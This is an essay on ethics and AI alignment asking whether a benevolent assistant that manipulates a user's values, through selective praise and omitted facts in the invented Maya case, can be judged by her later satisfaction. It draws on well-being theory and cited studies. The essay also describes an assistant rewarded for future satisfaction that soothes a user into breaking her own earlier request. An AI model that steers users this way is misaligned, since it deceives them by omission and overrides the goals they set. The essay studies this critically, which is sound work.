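# Can a well-meaning but manipulative AI be judged by the welfare of people whose values it has changed?

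## The question and a worked example

A benevolent manipulator is an agent that manipulates people and aims only at their good. Philosophers usually discuss such agents in debates about paternalism, the practice of steering people for their own benefit. Conversational AI has made the case practical, because many people now consult an assistant about jobs, relationships and plans, and an assistant can influence what its users want as well as how much of it they get. People usually find out whether help did any good by asking the person who received it. But if the help also changed the standards by which that person judges, the answer is partly a result of the influence being evaluated.

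In an invented case, Maya works part-time and plays in an amateur orchestra. Her AI assistant's only purpose is to make her happier and more successful, and nobody profits from the direction her life takes. The assistant finds that she responds to praise, so it praises the reports she finishes and says little about her concerts. When she asks how to spend a free weekend, it suggests a management course first. When she is tired, it mentions the long drive to rehearsal but not how cheerful she usually is on the way home. Everything it tells her is true. A year later her firm has promoted her, she is more satisfied than before, and she no longer cares about music.

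We can now judge her year by her earlier values, which she held before the assistant influenced her, or by her later values, which she has held since. Suppose we could use each set of values to score, from 0 to 10, both the life she leads and the life she would have led without the assistant.

| | Life without the assistant | Life with the assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score by her earlier values | 7 | 4 | −3 |
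| Score by her later values | 3 | 9 | +6 |
| Satisfaction as reported at the time | 7 | 9 | +2 |

The bottom row combines one number from each of the rows above it. Without the assistant, Maya would have kept her earlier values and reported a 7. With it, she holds her later values and reports a 9. The gain of 2 therefore reflects a change in both her life and the standard she judges it by, and it can be split in two ways. If we change the life first and keep her earlier values, the score falls by 3, from 7 to 4, and switching to her later values then adds 5. If we change the standard first, the score for the life with the orchestra falls by 4, from 7 to 3, although nothing in that life has changed, and moving to the new life then adds 6. The total is 2 either way, but part of it comes from the change of standard rather than from any change in how Maya lives.

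The +2 also depends on the assumption that a 7 from the earlier Maya and a 9 from the later one are on a common scale. The −3 and the +6 don't need this assumption, because each compares scores within a single set of standards.

More satisfaction data would not help to choose among the three figures. Suppose a trial gives the assistant to half of a thousand people like Maya, and average satisfaction is 9 with it and 7 without it. A larger sample or a better questionnaire would make the estimated effect of +2 more precise. Follow-up would be useful, since a collapse in satisfaction after five years would count against the assistant even by the later values. But as long as the satisfaction lasts, each new score from the assistant group still reflects those later values. The researchers could fill in the missing cells of the table by describing the promoted life to the control group, who would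 give it a 4, and the musical life to the assistant group, who would give it a 3. They would then have the complete table but still have three figures, because satisfaction scores don't show which values should be used to judge the effect.

Asking Maya about the assistant has the same problem, because she would recommend it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised advice, participants moved towards the AI's ranking of the options, but the researchers detected no matching change in how favourably participants rated the AI. Regret is not a better guide either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, counts a distortion of values as having taken hold only if the user later regrets or disowns the value, so it would not count a change as complete as Maya's.

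Experiments have already produced small changes of this kind. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) found that a short chat with an AI instructed to recommend nothing temporarily shifted people's priorities towards self-enhancement. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reported shifts in moral judgement that lasted 14 days. Maya's case extrapolates from such results, since a year is much longer than two weeks and losing a love of music is a much larger change than a shift in judgement.

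### The same numbers in a case most people approve of

Many readers will feel that the assistant wronged Maya and will take −3 as the correct figure. A second invented case makes that choice harder to defend as a general rule.

A man believes he deserves no rest, so he works through evenings and weekends. His assistant, built for the same purpose as Maya's, uses the same methods. It compliments him on the days he stops early, and it mentions the colleague who took a holiday and came back well, but not the one who took a holiday and lost an account. A year later he sleeps properly, sees his friends, and finds his old belief slightly absurd. His scores are the same as Maya's. By his earlier values, his life scores 7 without the assistant, for its discipline, and 4 with it, for its idleness. By his later values, it scores 3 without the assistant and 9 with it. His reported satisfaction rises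 from 7 to 9.

Most readers will be glad for him. Since the table is identical in both cases, the difference between the two verdicts must come from something outside it. Perhaps readers think his old belief was false, suspect that somebody drummed it into him, or hold that rest is good for people whether or not they value it. A reader who admires relentless work, or who thinks amateur music matters little compared with a career, might reach the opposite verdicts from the same numbers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, construct a similar pair, in which one AI draws a user into conspiracy theories and another nudges a tired user to exercise, and show that the two cases have the same mathematical structure. They add that the nudge is open to challenge too, because the tired user may be right to want to be left alone.

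The man's case also counts against siding with the earlier values on principle, since that rule would have protected the belief that was making him miserable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues more generally that an AI that anchors people to their present values may keep them from the experiences through which they grow. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a single-author abstract, says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. That describes the goal well enough, but it doesn't explain how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

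Limiting how far an assistant may shift anyone's values would not be enough either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, with particular concern for shifts that leave the person "worse off". If Maya's and the man's preferences have shifted equally far, the limit treats them alike. The "worse off" criterion could distinguish them, but only with a measure of welfare that stays fixed while values change, and Maya's table has none.

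### What the words mean

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the word "for" to separate welfare from aesthetic and moral value. Maya's departure may make the concerts worse, but that is a loss to the audience, and whether it is a loss to Maya is a separate question. Psychologists often measure happiness as self-reported satisfaction with life, and *Well-Being* observes that many of them seem to assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it. If they are right, the bottom row of the table is close to being the right one to read. Philosophers dispute this assumption, so a definition of welfare should leave the question open.

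Preferences rank options, and values are the more lasting standards by which a person ranks them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that economists, logicians and philosophers treat the notion differently, but the idea of ranking is enough here. When Maya skips a rehearsal because a deadline is near, her preference for that evening has changed but her values have not. If she learns that the conductor has left and the orchestra is playing badly, she may prefer to stay at home most weeks and still care about music as much as ever. The assistant changed her values, so that music stopped being one of the things that make an evening worth choosing. The term "preference shaping" covers influence on either preferences or values, whether or not it is intended.

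Manipulation is influence whose methods are chosen because they work, not because they show the person good reasons. Persuasion, as used here, offers reasons and leaves the person to weigh them. To persuade Maya, an assistant could have told her what promotion would pay, how many evenings it would take, and how people who gave up playing tend to feel about it later, and then accepted whatever she decided. The actual assistant left out any fact that weighed against the choice it was steering her toward. It told no lies, but manipulation doesn't require them, since a selection of true statements can hide a reason as well as a falsehood can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which Maya never faced, and describes a long disagreement over whether manipulation is essentially bypassing reason, trickery or pressure.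 The definition used here is closest to that of the philosopher Michael Klenk, for whom manipulation is influencing someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. The AI developer Anthropic draws a similar line when it warns of assistants that steer users in ways that "distort rather than inform".

Benevolence here means aiming at another person's good with no competing interest. This is a strong assumption, but it sets aside the exploitation that is enough to condemn much real manipulation. The harder problem remains of whether manipulation can be judged by the welfare of the person whose values it changes. Even a benevolent assistant needs some account of what Maya's good is. If it measures her good by her reported satisfaction, it can raise that measure either by improving her life or by changing what satisfies her, and its kind intentions give it no reason to prefer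 the first.

### Why success does not escape the problem

One might hope to measure success more objectively than happiness. Maya's promotion and the salary in her contract do not depend on her mood, so an evaluator could ignore her satisfaction and record only what she has achieved.

But an achievement counts as success only by some standard, and Maya's standard has changed. At the start of the year, success for her included holding her part in a difficult symphony and keeping her working hours short enough to practise. By that standard the promotion was partly a failure, since it used up her evenings. By her later standard it is the main success of her adult life. Her salary is the same in both cases, but its worth depends on which standard is used. An evaluator could avoid this problem by choosing a fixed standard, such as income. That would replace both of Maya's standards with the evaluator's,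 and playing in the orchestra would not count as success even at the start of the year.

Happiness may have the better claim to neutrality. Someone who thinks of happiness as pleasant feeling, rather than a judgment about one's life, can say that an hour of enjoyment feels just as pleasant to Maya whatever she values, so changing her values does not corrupt the measurement. They would still need to show that her reports of satisfaction track the feeling rather than the judgment, and that pleasant feeling is all there is to a life going well.

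### Three questions that are easy to run together

Someone who objects to Maya's assistant may mean that it left her worse off, that it should not have influenced her in that way, or that it was not aligned with her. Each complaint needs different evidence, and answering one does not answer the others.

Whether the assistant made Maya better off is a question about welfare. Answering it requires a standard for comparing the life she has with the life she would have had. The assistant's methods matter only through their effects, so if flattery and honest advice had led to exactly the same life, with the same experiences, the answer would be the same for both.

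Whether the influence was wrong in itself depends on the methods used. Manipulation can benefit its target, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation reports few if any defenders of the view that it is wrong only when and because it harms. In one of the entry's examples, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. It seems plausible that he acted rightly on balance, but that an honest way of helping her would have been better. If so, manipulation is still partly wrong even when the outcome is good and the person acts on her own considered choice. The assistant may therefore have wronged Maya by manipulating her even if she is better off, and we can't infer from the manipulation that her life got worse.

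The AI is aligned with Maya if it acts according to her preferences, but here those preferences are hard to identify. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to keep her eating healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training has rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly, but she is content and fully agrees with what the assistant did. At the time of her request, she would have been horrified by this outcome. An assistant can therefore be aligned with the preferences a person ends up with while betraying the ones she had at the start.

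The word "preferences" can cover several different standards. Carroll and colleagues cite a list by the philosopher Iason Gabriel of the things that people might want an AI to be aligned with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interest or well-being, and values. If Maya had told her assistant to make her happier and more successful, it followed her instructions, at least as she now understands them. If she had also said in January that she meant to keep playing, it defeated an expressed intention. Her revealed preferences, the ones her choices show, favour the career by the end of the year, and the assistant served them after helping to produce them. Her informed preferences are what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, including what the assistant had been doing, and they may depend on whether she learns those facts before the year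 or after it. Judging by well-being raises the question of whether she is better off again. Judging by values gives one answer for each of the first two rows of the table.

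## What theories of well-being say about a life improved by changed values

Whether Maya's 9 is better for her than the 7 she would otherwise have reported depends on what makes a life go well. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, sorted the answers into three kinds, a classification most philosophers of well-being still use. According to hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. According to desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. According to objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. All three are about what is good for a person in itself, so Maya's salary matters only through what it brings her, and the theories differ on what it would have to bring.

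### Feeling better

Hedonists hold that pleasure alone makes a life better in itself and pain alone makes it worse. On this view, if Maya's year with the assistant had a better balance of pleasure over pain than the year she would otherwise have had, she was better off, whatever the assistant's methods.

One attraction of this view was that pleasant feeling seemed neutral between her earlier and later values. Whether it is neutral depends on what pleasure is. Narrow Hedonists, as Parfit calls them, think pleasure is one distinctive kind of experience. He replies that quenching a thirst, listening to music, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no common quality, except that people want these experiences while having them. He therefore prefers Preference-Hedonism, on which one experience is better for a person than another if the person prefers it. His example is Freud,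 who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On Preference-Hedonism, thinking in torment was better for Freud.

On this version, changing what Maya prefers changes how good her experiences are. A rehearsal with the same sounds and the same ache in the shoulder could be a good evening in January and a poor one in December. The philosopher L. W. Sumner makes a related distinction in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* between bodily pleasures, which people like for the way they feel, and other enjoyments, which feel good because the person already values their object. A hot bath belongs to the first group and a promotion to the second. Maya's baths are equally pleasant before and after the year, but the rise from 7 to 9 comes mostly from enjoyments that depend on what she values.

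The best-known argument against hedonism is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person in the machine floats in a tank, has whatever experiences they chose, and doesn't remember plugging in. If only states of mind mattered to how well a life goes, nobody would have a reason to refuse a lifetime in the machine, yet refusing seems sensible to many people. Sumner thinks the lesson is harder to draw than it looks. People who imagine the tank also imagine power cuts and sadistic operators, so their refusal may be ordinary caution. Most of us also sometimes choose small illusions, such as a film, without feeling that we have wasted our time.

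Sumner accepts that people sometimes care how things are as well as how they seem. Someone who discovers that the affection around them was a pretence is hurt and angry, which would be odd if only the feeling of being loved had mattered. He concludes that welfare can't consist only of states of mind. But he still thinks hedonists were right that nothing makes a life better or worse unless it affects the person's experience somehow.

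This argument is a weak objection to what Maya's assistant did. The experience machine fakes the world and leaves people's desires alone, whereas the assistant changed Maya's desires and her firm really did promote her. Someone who rejects hedonism because of the machine can still think Maya is better off, since she is satisfied with events that actually happened.

### Satisfying a desire that someone else created

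The simplest desire theory counts the fulfilment of any desire as a benefit. Parfit rejects it with an example in which he meets a stranger once and hopes the stranger will recover from a disease. If the stranger recovers years later and Parfit never hears of it, Parfit's own life has not gone better. He suggests counting only desires about one's own life, a view he calls the Success Theory. On this theory the desires must actually be fulfilled, so a person who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off for being deceived even if they never find out.

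The Success Theory still leaves open how to combine a person's desires. Summative versions give each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled one a negative number, according to its strength, and add them up. To test this, Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug and supply you with it for life. Every morning you would wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection would be pleasant or painful, but the desire would become painful if you went an hour without the drug. Most people would decline, and would regret the addiction if he went ahead. But suppose that each morning's desire has a strength of 10, and the standing wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2 a day. A year of the drug then adds 3,650 and subtracts 730, so a Summative theory implies that Parfit has benefited you greatly. He finds this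 implausible, and concludes that producing a desire and then fulfilling it need not benefit anyone.

Parfit shows that we cannot repair the theory by ignoring every desire a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain would prefer not to have the desire for the pain to stop, and that desire surely counts. He appeals instead to global preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted to a drug, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. On this view, those preferences determine whether the addiction makes your life better or worse. Your desire for the drug each morning adds nothing, since you already took it into account in forming the global preference.

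In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Keyun Ruan (2026) describes a commercial counterpart of the drug. Ruan argues that economists can treat choices as evidence of welfare only if the choices come from outside the system they are evaluating, and that an AI product may become very good at "satisfying wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". The paper is a conceptual review and does not measure how often this happens. If it does happen, adding up fulfilled desires would count inducing those wants as a benefit in its own right.

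In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood defends the adding-up approach. He points out that a person who strongly wants the injection, knows it is happening and goes on wanting it throughout is having a pleasant experience by Parfit's own account of pleasure. The drug then resembles a harmless food that a friend introduces you to and that you come to crave, like morning coffee, and it is hard to see what is bad about it. Heathwood compares the wish not to be addicted with the scruples of someone whose severe religious upbringing has left them disapproving of innocent pleasures, and who would be best off losing those scruples. He also finds the notion of a global preference unclear, since a single morning's injection is also a part of life that one can consider as a whole.

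His comparison fits the man in the earlier example who believed he deserved no rest. It suggests that someone can benefit from gaining a desire or losing an aversion, even if another agent caused the change. Parfit's case therefore shows at most that the number and strength of fulfilled desires can't be all that matters.

Global preferences don't settle Maya's case in any event. The addict would rather not be addicted, with or without the injection. Parfit relies on this stability when he describes the many cases in which a person would globally prefer one alternative "whichever way his actual life went". But Maya's global preference changed along with her life. Comparing the two lives as wholes, she would have chosen the one with the orchestra in January and the other in December.

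Parfit discusses a small case of this kind, in which he can either read *King Lear* at home or go to a party, and will be glad of whichever he chooses. If we consider only the preferences he would have after choosing, each evening is better than the other, which is a contradiction. He solves this by comparing the strength of those preferences. If he would be only mildly glad of the party but very glad of the reading, then reading gives him the better evening. Maya would prefer the orchestra by 3 points if left alone, but she prefers the career by 6 points after a year with the assistant. By Parfit's rule, the career is therefore better for her. But the assistant caused her later preference to be that strong, and an assistant that followed the rule would have reason to instil whatever preferences it could make strongest.

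Heathwood calls his version of the larger case the Brand-New Life. An eccentric billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends and a career you don't want, and to give you a pill that gradually makes you want all of them and stop missing your old life. Your new life would fulfil far more of your new desires than your present life fulfils of your present ones. Heathwood thinks few people with a decent life would even consider the offer. He describes two ways to judge it, using the philosopher Eden Lin's terms. Same World Subjectivism judges each life by the desires the person has within it, which makes the new life better. Actual World Subjectivism judges every possible life by the desires the person actually has, which seems to make staying better.

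The actual-world approach cannot guide an assistant beforehand, because whatever the assistant does turns out to have been right. If it leaves Maya alone, her actual values are the earlier ones, and the career would have been worse for her. If it intervenes, her actual values are the later ones, and the career is better. Heathwood adds that the approach would count your usual dull meal as better for you than an unfamiliar cuisine you would love, merely because you don't want to try it yet. He therefore accepts that the Brand-New Life would be better for him. He also says he would refuse it, and that refusing does not seem irrational, though he leaves open why. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay about a similar pill, suggests instead that replacing a person's goals and loved ones against their present preference could be worse for them despite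 the gain in lifetime well-being.

### When every want is satisfied

Another philosophical paper, *The Desire Machine*, takes the same-world approach to its limit. It imagines a machine that makes its users want everything that actually happens, which leaves them perfectly satisfied and with no motivation to change anything. Hedonists have to recommend the machine, and so do desire theorists who judge by the desires people end up with. The paper's argument begins with how to judge a change of desire. Judging it by the earlier desires seems too conservative, since that would count most of growing up as a mistake. Judging it by the later desires does not by itself favour one possible new desire over another, so it seems reasonable to break ties by choosing the desire that is easier to satisfy, such as wanting to take up woodworking rather than go to Mars. On that reasoning, the best desires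 are those already satisfied, which are the ones the machine gives its users.

As a remedy, the paper proposes asking whether a desire fits its object, as one can ask whether a fear fits a real danger. A satisfied desire then adds more to well-being the more desirable its object is. This doesn't require a single list for everyone, because what is fitting can vary. Dog food, for example, is desirable for a dog. The users of the machine come to want injustice and stagnation, which are hardly desirable, so satisfying those desires perfectly adds little to their well-being. Few people would call Maya's desire for a career, which she works hard for, unfitting. We still have to ask whether it is less fitting than her love of music, which is the question we began with.

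The paper also considers a milder remedy, which allows only changes that extend a person's existing desires coherently. It rejects this as too strict in some cases, because an adult's desires are not a coherent extension of the desires they had at five, and too lax in others, because a thoroughly bad set of desires can be coherent.

### Wants that adapt to what is available

People can become more satisfied because they come to want less. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference, and contrasts it with deliberate character planning, in which people set out to want what they can have. The fox neither chooses nor notices the process that changes its preference.

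The economist Amartya Sen argued against measuring welfare by happiness or desire, because a hopeless beggar or a landless labourer may have learned to be content with very little, and a measure based on contentment would hide their deprivation. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) makes a similar argument about women in India, including one who saw being paid less than men for heavy labour as simply the way things were. Both concluded that welfare assessments need to look at what people are able to do and be, which Sen called their capabilities.

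Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that adaptive preferences are not always defective. People constantly adjust their wants to what is feasible, often sensibly. A runner who comes to love swimming after a knee injury has an adaptive preference, but hardly a suspect one. Bruckner considers an adaptive preference acceptable if the person endorses it on reflection. Maya would endorse hers, so his test faces the same difficulty as asking her.

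Maya fits the pattern only partly. Nothing put the orchestra out of her reach at the start of the year, and her interest in it declined because of praise and selected facts. Later, as her new job took up more evenings, losing interest also spared her some frustration, which is closer to the fox's case. Sen's examples are persuasive because we have independent evidence of deprivation. The labourer's contentment seems a poor guide to his welfare because we can see that he is hungry and insecure. Maya's case has no such visible deprivation, and without it an adapted preference does not show that a person is badly off.

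### Judging from a list

An objective list would supply the independent standard. Parfit suggests that the good things might include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, and being aware of true beauty. The bad things might include being deceived, betrayed or manipulated. On such a list, Maya has lost some awareness of beauty and one kind of ability, but has developed other abilities at work. On this view, the assistant's manipulation also directly lowers her welfare, whatever it led to.

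With a list, we can criticise an influence even if the person affected approves of it, but someone has to write the list and set the weights. Being manipulated may be bad for Maya, but without a weight we can't tell whether it outweighs a promotion, and a designer who loves music would weigh the year differently from one who doesn't. Some philosophers, following Ronald Dworkin, add that nothing on a list improves a life unless the person endorses it, so the assessment would again depend partly on Maya's changed judgement.

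Parfit ends with a composite view, on which what is good for people is to do worthwhile things while strongly wanting to do them. Neither part has much value alone. This explains why changing someone's desires can benefit them. For example, a person who gets nothing from spending time with friends would gain by coming to care about them. The view also explains Maya's loss. Sending her back to the orchestra would not undo it, because playing music she no longer cares about would be worth little to her.

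Capability theories require less than a full account of the good life. Nussbaum's list includes bodily health, imagination, practical reason and play. It concerns what people are able to do and leaves them to decide whether to do it. By this standard Maya may seem hardly worse off, since the orchestra would presumably take her back. The assistant damaged her interest in an option she still has. Ruan's theory comes closer to capturing this damage because it counts agency as part of value, including informed choice, the ability to leave, and the capacity to revise one's ends. The assistant impaired informed choice by leaving out facts. Ruan also holds that people should decide on the dimensions, weights and minimum standards through open procedures that those affected can contest. This identifies who writes the list but leaves its contents to them.

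Developers already face the practical problem of choosing a standard. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, that providers of language models should offer an optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Current models learn largely from people's judgements of single answers, which rewards models for pleasing them. The paper defines well-being as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, without committing to any one philosophical theory. Its suggested measures include regret, progress towards goals, and established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which researchers could administer days or weeks after a conversation.

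Maya's assistant would score well on all of these if progress were measured against her current goals. Measuring progress towards the goals she stated in January would reveal the loss, provided that somebody had recorded them and not replaced them with her later answers. Anderson and colleagues also propose that a model should explain its pushback in terms of the user's stated goals, that users should be able to override it, and that training should explicitly limit manipulation. Those safeguards would have ruled out much of what the assistant did, but they regulate its conduct and do not rely on well-being scores.

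### Happiness that has to be authentic

Sumner tried to keep the person's own judgement at the centre of welfare without counting the contented labourer as well off. Petersen's *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (2008) reconstructs Sumner's theory from *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996). On this theory, welfare consists in authentic happiness, which means that a person finds their life satisfying and that this satisfaction is informed and autonomous. To be informed, it cannot rest on false beliefs about parts of life that matter to the person. To be autonomous, it cannot be the product of such things as coercion, indoctrination or exploitation.

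The standard case for the information requirement is a businessman who dies happy, unaware that his wife was unfaithful, his children were using him and his business partner was stealing from the firm. Sumner counts people as well informed when no further information would make them evaluate their lives differently. If the businessman had learned the truth, he might have called his life a farce or still thought it was great, and Sumner leaves that judgment to him. If learning about the assistant's praise and omissions would make Maya think less of her year, her present satisfaction isn't informed, but if it wouldn't change her view, her satisfaction may be.

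Petersen points out that Sumner does not say which verdict has authority when a person's informed and autonomous judgments of the same period conflict. Suppose a person is happy during one period without knowing some important fact. She later learns it and decides that the period did not go well, and later still, with the same information but different values, she decides that it did. If the latest verdict always counts, how well last year went can change every time her values change. An assistant that goes on advising Maya could then improve her past by influencing how she sees it. Petersen also objects that the requirement misjudges suffering. A person threatened with a toy gun that she thinks is real has a terrible few seconds, but on Sumner's theory her false belief seems to prevent those seconds from counting as negative welfare.

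The autonomy requirement bears on Maya more directly, and Sumner leaves it less developed. Nobody coerced her, and a benevolent assistant does not exploit her. But we have to decide whether a year of selective praise and selective facts is close enough to indoctrination before we know whether her 9 reflects any welfare at all. That is a question about the influence, so on this theory welfare cannot be independent evidence that the influence was acceptable. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) proposes the more definite condition that satisfying a preference contributes to a good life only if the preference has no covert explanation. Maya's new preference probably fails this condition, but again because of how it arose.

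Sumner's condition gives an awkward result for the overworked man. His assistant used the same methods as Maya's, so if her satisfaction doesn't count, neither does his. If someone had drummed his old belief into him, his earlier satisfaction wouldn't count either, leaving nothing to compare. Hawkins makes a similar general objection in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, arguing that Sumner's appeal to the social origins of people's values cannot correct poor ones. A person can adopt a self-punishing standard without being manipulated, then lose it through manipulation.

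Petersen mentions a softer version on which inauthentic happiness still counts, but for less. Maya's year would then be a loss if the discount were more than about 22 per cent, which would bring a 9 below a 7. The theory gives no way to choose between a discount of 10 per cent and one of 50.

### Goods that both sets of values rank high

A defender of judging by welfare can grant all of this and point out that Maya's earlier and later values overlap. She wanted to be healthy in January and still does. If the assistant had improved only her health, the change would be a gain by both sets of values, so it would not matter which we used. The same may hold for friendship, freedom from pain, and the capacity to make her own choices. Parfit's addiction case is similar, since the person would judge the drug the same way with or without it.

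Suppose that the assistant also persuaded Maya to sleep more, and that we could divide her scores among three goods.

| | Health | Music | Career | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier values, without the assistant | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Earlier values, with the assistant | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Later values, without the assistant | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Later values, with the assistant | 2 | 0 | 7 | 9 |

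Better health counts as a gain of 1 by both the earlier and the later values, and the promotion also counts as a gain by both, though of different sizes. But the year is worse overall by the earlier values and better by the later ones, because only the earlier values count a loss of 5 in music. For the year to be an improvement by the earlier values, the health gain would have had to be worth more than 4 points. Agreement about particular goods therefore leads to agreement about the whole life only when nothing else important has changed, or when the shared gains outweigh the losses, judged by the values that count them as losses.

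The reply is therefore most useful for finding failures. If an assistant's users report more satisfaction but are sleeping badly, losing their friends and going into debt, an evaluator can object without choosing between their earlier and later values, unless gains elsewhere are large enough to compensate. Researchers can also check health and debt without relying on users' opinions of their lives. A good record on the same items would show that the assistant had avoided these harms, but it would not help an evaluator judge the orchestra case.

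The capacity to choose seems the most promising shared good, since both Mayas presumably want to run their own lives. If both also want not to be steered, the Success Theory would count the steering as bad for her by either standard, even if she never learned of it. But people who value their independence differ in how much they would give up for it. Sumner quotes the philosopher James Griffin, who says he would refuse a personal despot who could give him more desirable states of mind than he could give himself, "at least so long as your record would not be much better than mine". Maya in December may think the assistant's record was much better than her own.

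Her answer also shows that an assistant's influence can change which values she holds both before and after. If the assistant made her care less about choosing for herself, that would no longer be a shared value, and an evaluator who looked only at what ranks high in both sets of values would miss the loss. Recording her values before the assistant starts work would at least reveal the change, though it would not show whether she was right to let that value go.

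In the overworked man's case, the restriction leaves out his free evenings and time with friends, which most people would regard as the main improvement in his life, because he used to regard them as idleness. His better sleep may be good by both his earlier and later values, since he wanted to be fit for work even before his values changed.

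## Asking the person: endorsement before, after and at both times

Theories of well-being disagree about Maya's year, so an evaluator might let Maya decide. An endorsement test counts an influence as acceptable if the person affected approves of it, or would approve under stated conditions. The best-known one comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* (2008) recommends nudges, which are small changes in how institutions present choices, such as putting salad where people in a cafeteria will see it first. A nudge leaves every option open, and Thaler and Sunstein also require it to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

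### What the person is approving

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, treats welfare as the goal and people's own judgements as good but imperfect evidence of it. That evidence is clearest when a nudge helps someone reach an aim they already had. In one of his invented examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Luke is glad of the messages and would have welcomed them beforehand. Sunstein compares such nudges to a GPS device, which finds the route and leaves the destination to the driver. He takes a similar view of people who struggle with self-control. Another invented character, Ted, wishes he had never started smoking and finally quits when his government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent said they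 had a self-control problem.

Maya did not already want to give up music. Her assistant changed her goal, so it matters when an evaluator asks for her judgement and how much she knows when she gives it. *Nudge* answers both questions, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains in a blog post, *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021). Thaler and Sunstein ask whether the person would assent after the nudge if they had plenty of time to reflect, were free of biases and muddled thinking, and had all the available information relevant to the choice.

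The information condition makes the test stricter than a satisfaction survey or a star rating. In December Maya would recommend the assistant, but she doesn't know about its selective praise and omissions, and an evaluator who applied the test properly would tell her about them.

Once Maya knows, she can be glad of the career without being glad that the assistant steered her into it, just as someone can be happily married and still be furious to learn that his mother hid a rival's letters. Sunstein considers both attitudes. Luke is glad that the doctor sends the messages, but elsewhere Sunstein asks only whether people approve of the outcome that the nudge produced. If the evaluator asks about the outcome, Maya compares her 9 with the 3 she would now give a life with the orchestra, and the assistant passes easily. But she may be angry about the steering, so the assistant may fail if the evaluator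 asks about that instead.

By December Maya thinks of the orchestra as a drain on her evenings, and she may regard an omission that helped her leave it as a favour. Pettigrew suggests that even after a long campaign of subliminal messages or emotional blackmail, a person might value the result so much that they were happy about the campaign. How much Maya minds being steered also depends on her values, which the assistant changed.

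### Approval whichever way the nudge points

Sunstein describes several people who would approve of opposite nudges. Mary's insurer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world the insurer starts her on an expensive plan with generous cover, and she prefers that one. Thomas can't decide whether to have a risky operation. His doctor recommends it, stressing what he could lose without it, and he agrees to have it. In a parallel world the doctor advises against it, stressing what he could lose by having it, and he follows that advice too. Neither Mary nor Thomas seems to have had a settled preference before the nudge. Jonathan did have one. He liked talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings changed his mind, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it.

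Sunstein accepts that the test doesn't pick out one answer in cases like these, though it still excludes some. If the cafeteria's customers hated the salad, the nudge would fail the test. To choose among the nudges that pass, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or finding out what informed people typically select when they make an active choice.

Investigating Maya's welfare directly leads back to the theories that give conflicting answers about her. The other suggestion is more useful. Researchers could tell a thousand amateur musicians what a promotion would pay and how many evenings it would take up, without steering them, and record what they chose. If 900 kept playing, that would be good evidence that Maya, with her earlier values, would probably have done the same had her assistant been candid. The method would not help with the man who believed he deserved no rest, because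 well-informed people who share his belief would presumably keep working through their weekends.

The problem is worst for decisions that change people deeply. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences transformative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways they change people. An epistemic transformation, such as falling in love for the first time, teaches people what something is like when they could not have learned it otherwise. A personal transformation changes their core preferences or life goals. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test is indeterminate for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way. They think welfare might still resolve the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared on one scale.

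Maya's year was less dramatic than becoming a parent, and she could have formed a fair idea of what management is like. But the indeterminacy arises whenever each outcome brings with it the values that favour it, even if the person knows what the outcomes are like. An equally skilful assistant could have praised her concerts, mentioned the tedium of budget meetings, and left her a contented musician who was grateful for the advice. Either assistant would have won her approval, so her approval can't be a reason to prefer one over the other.

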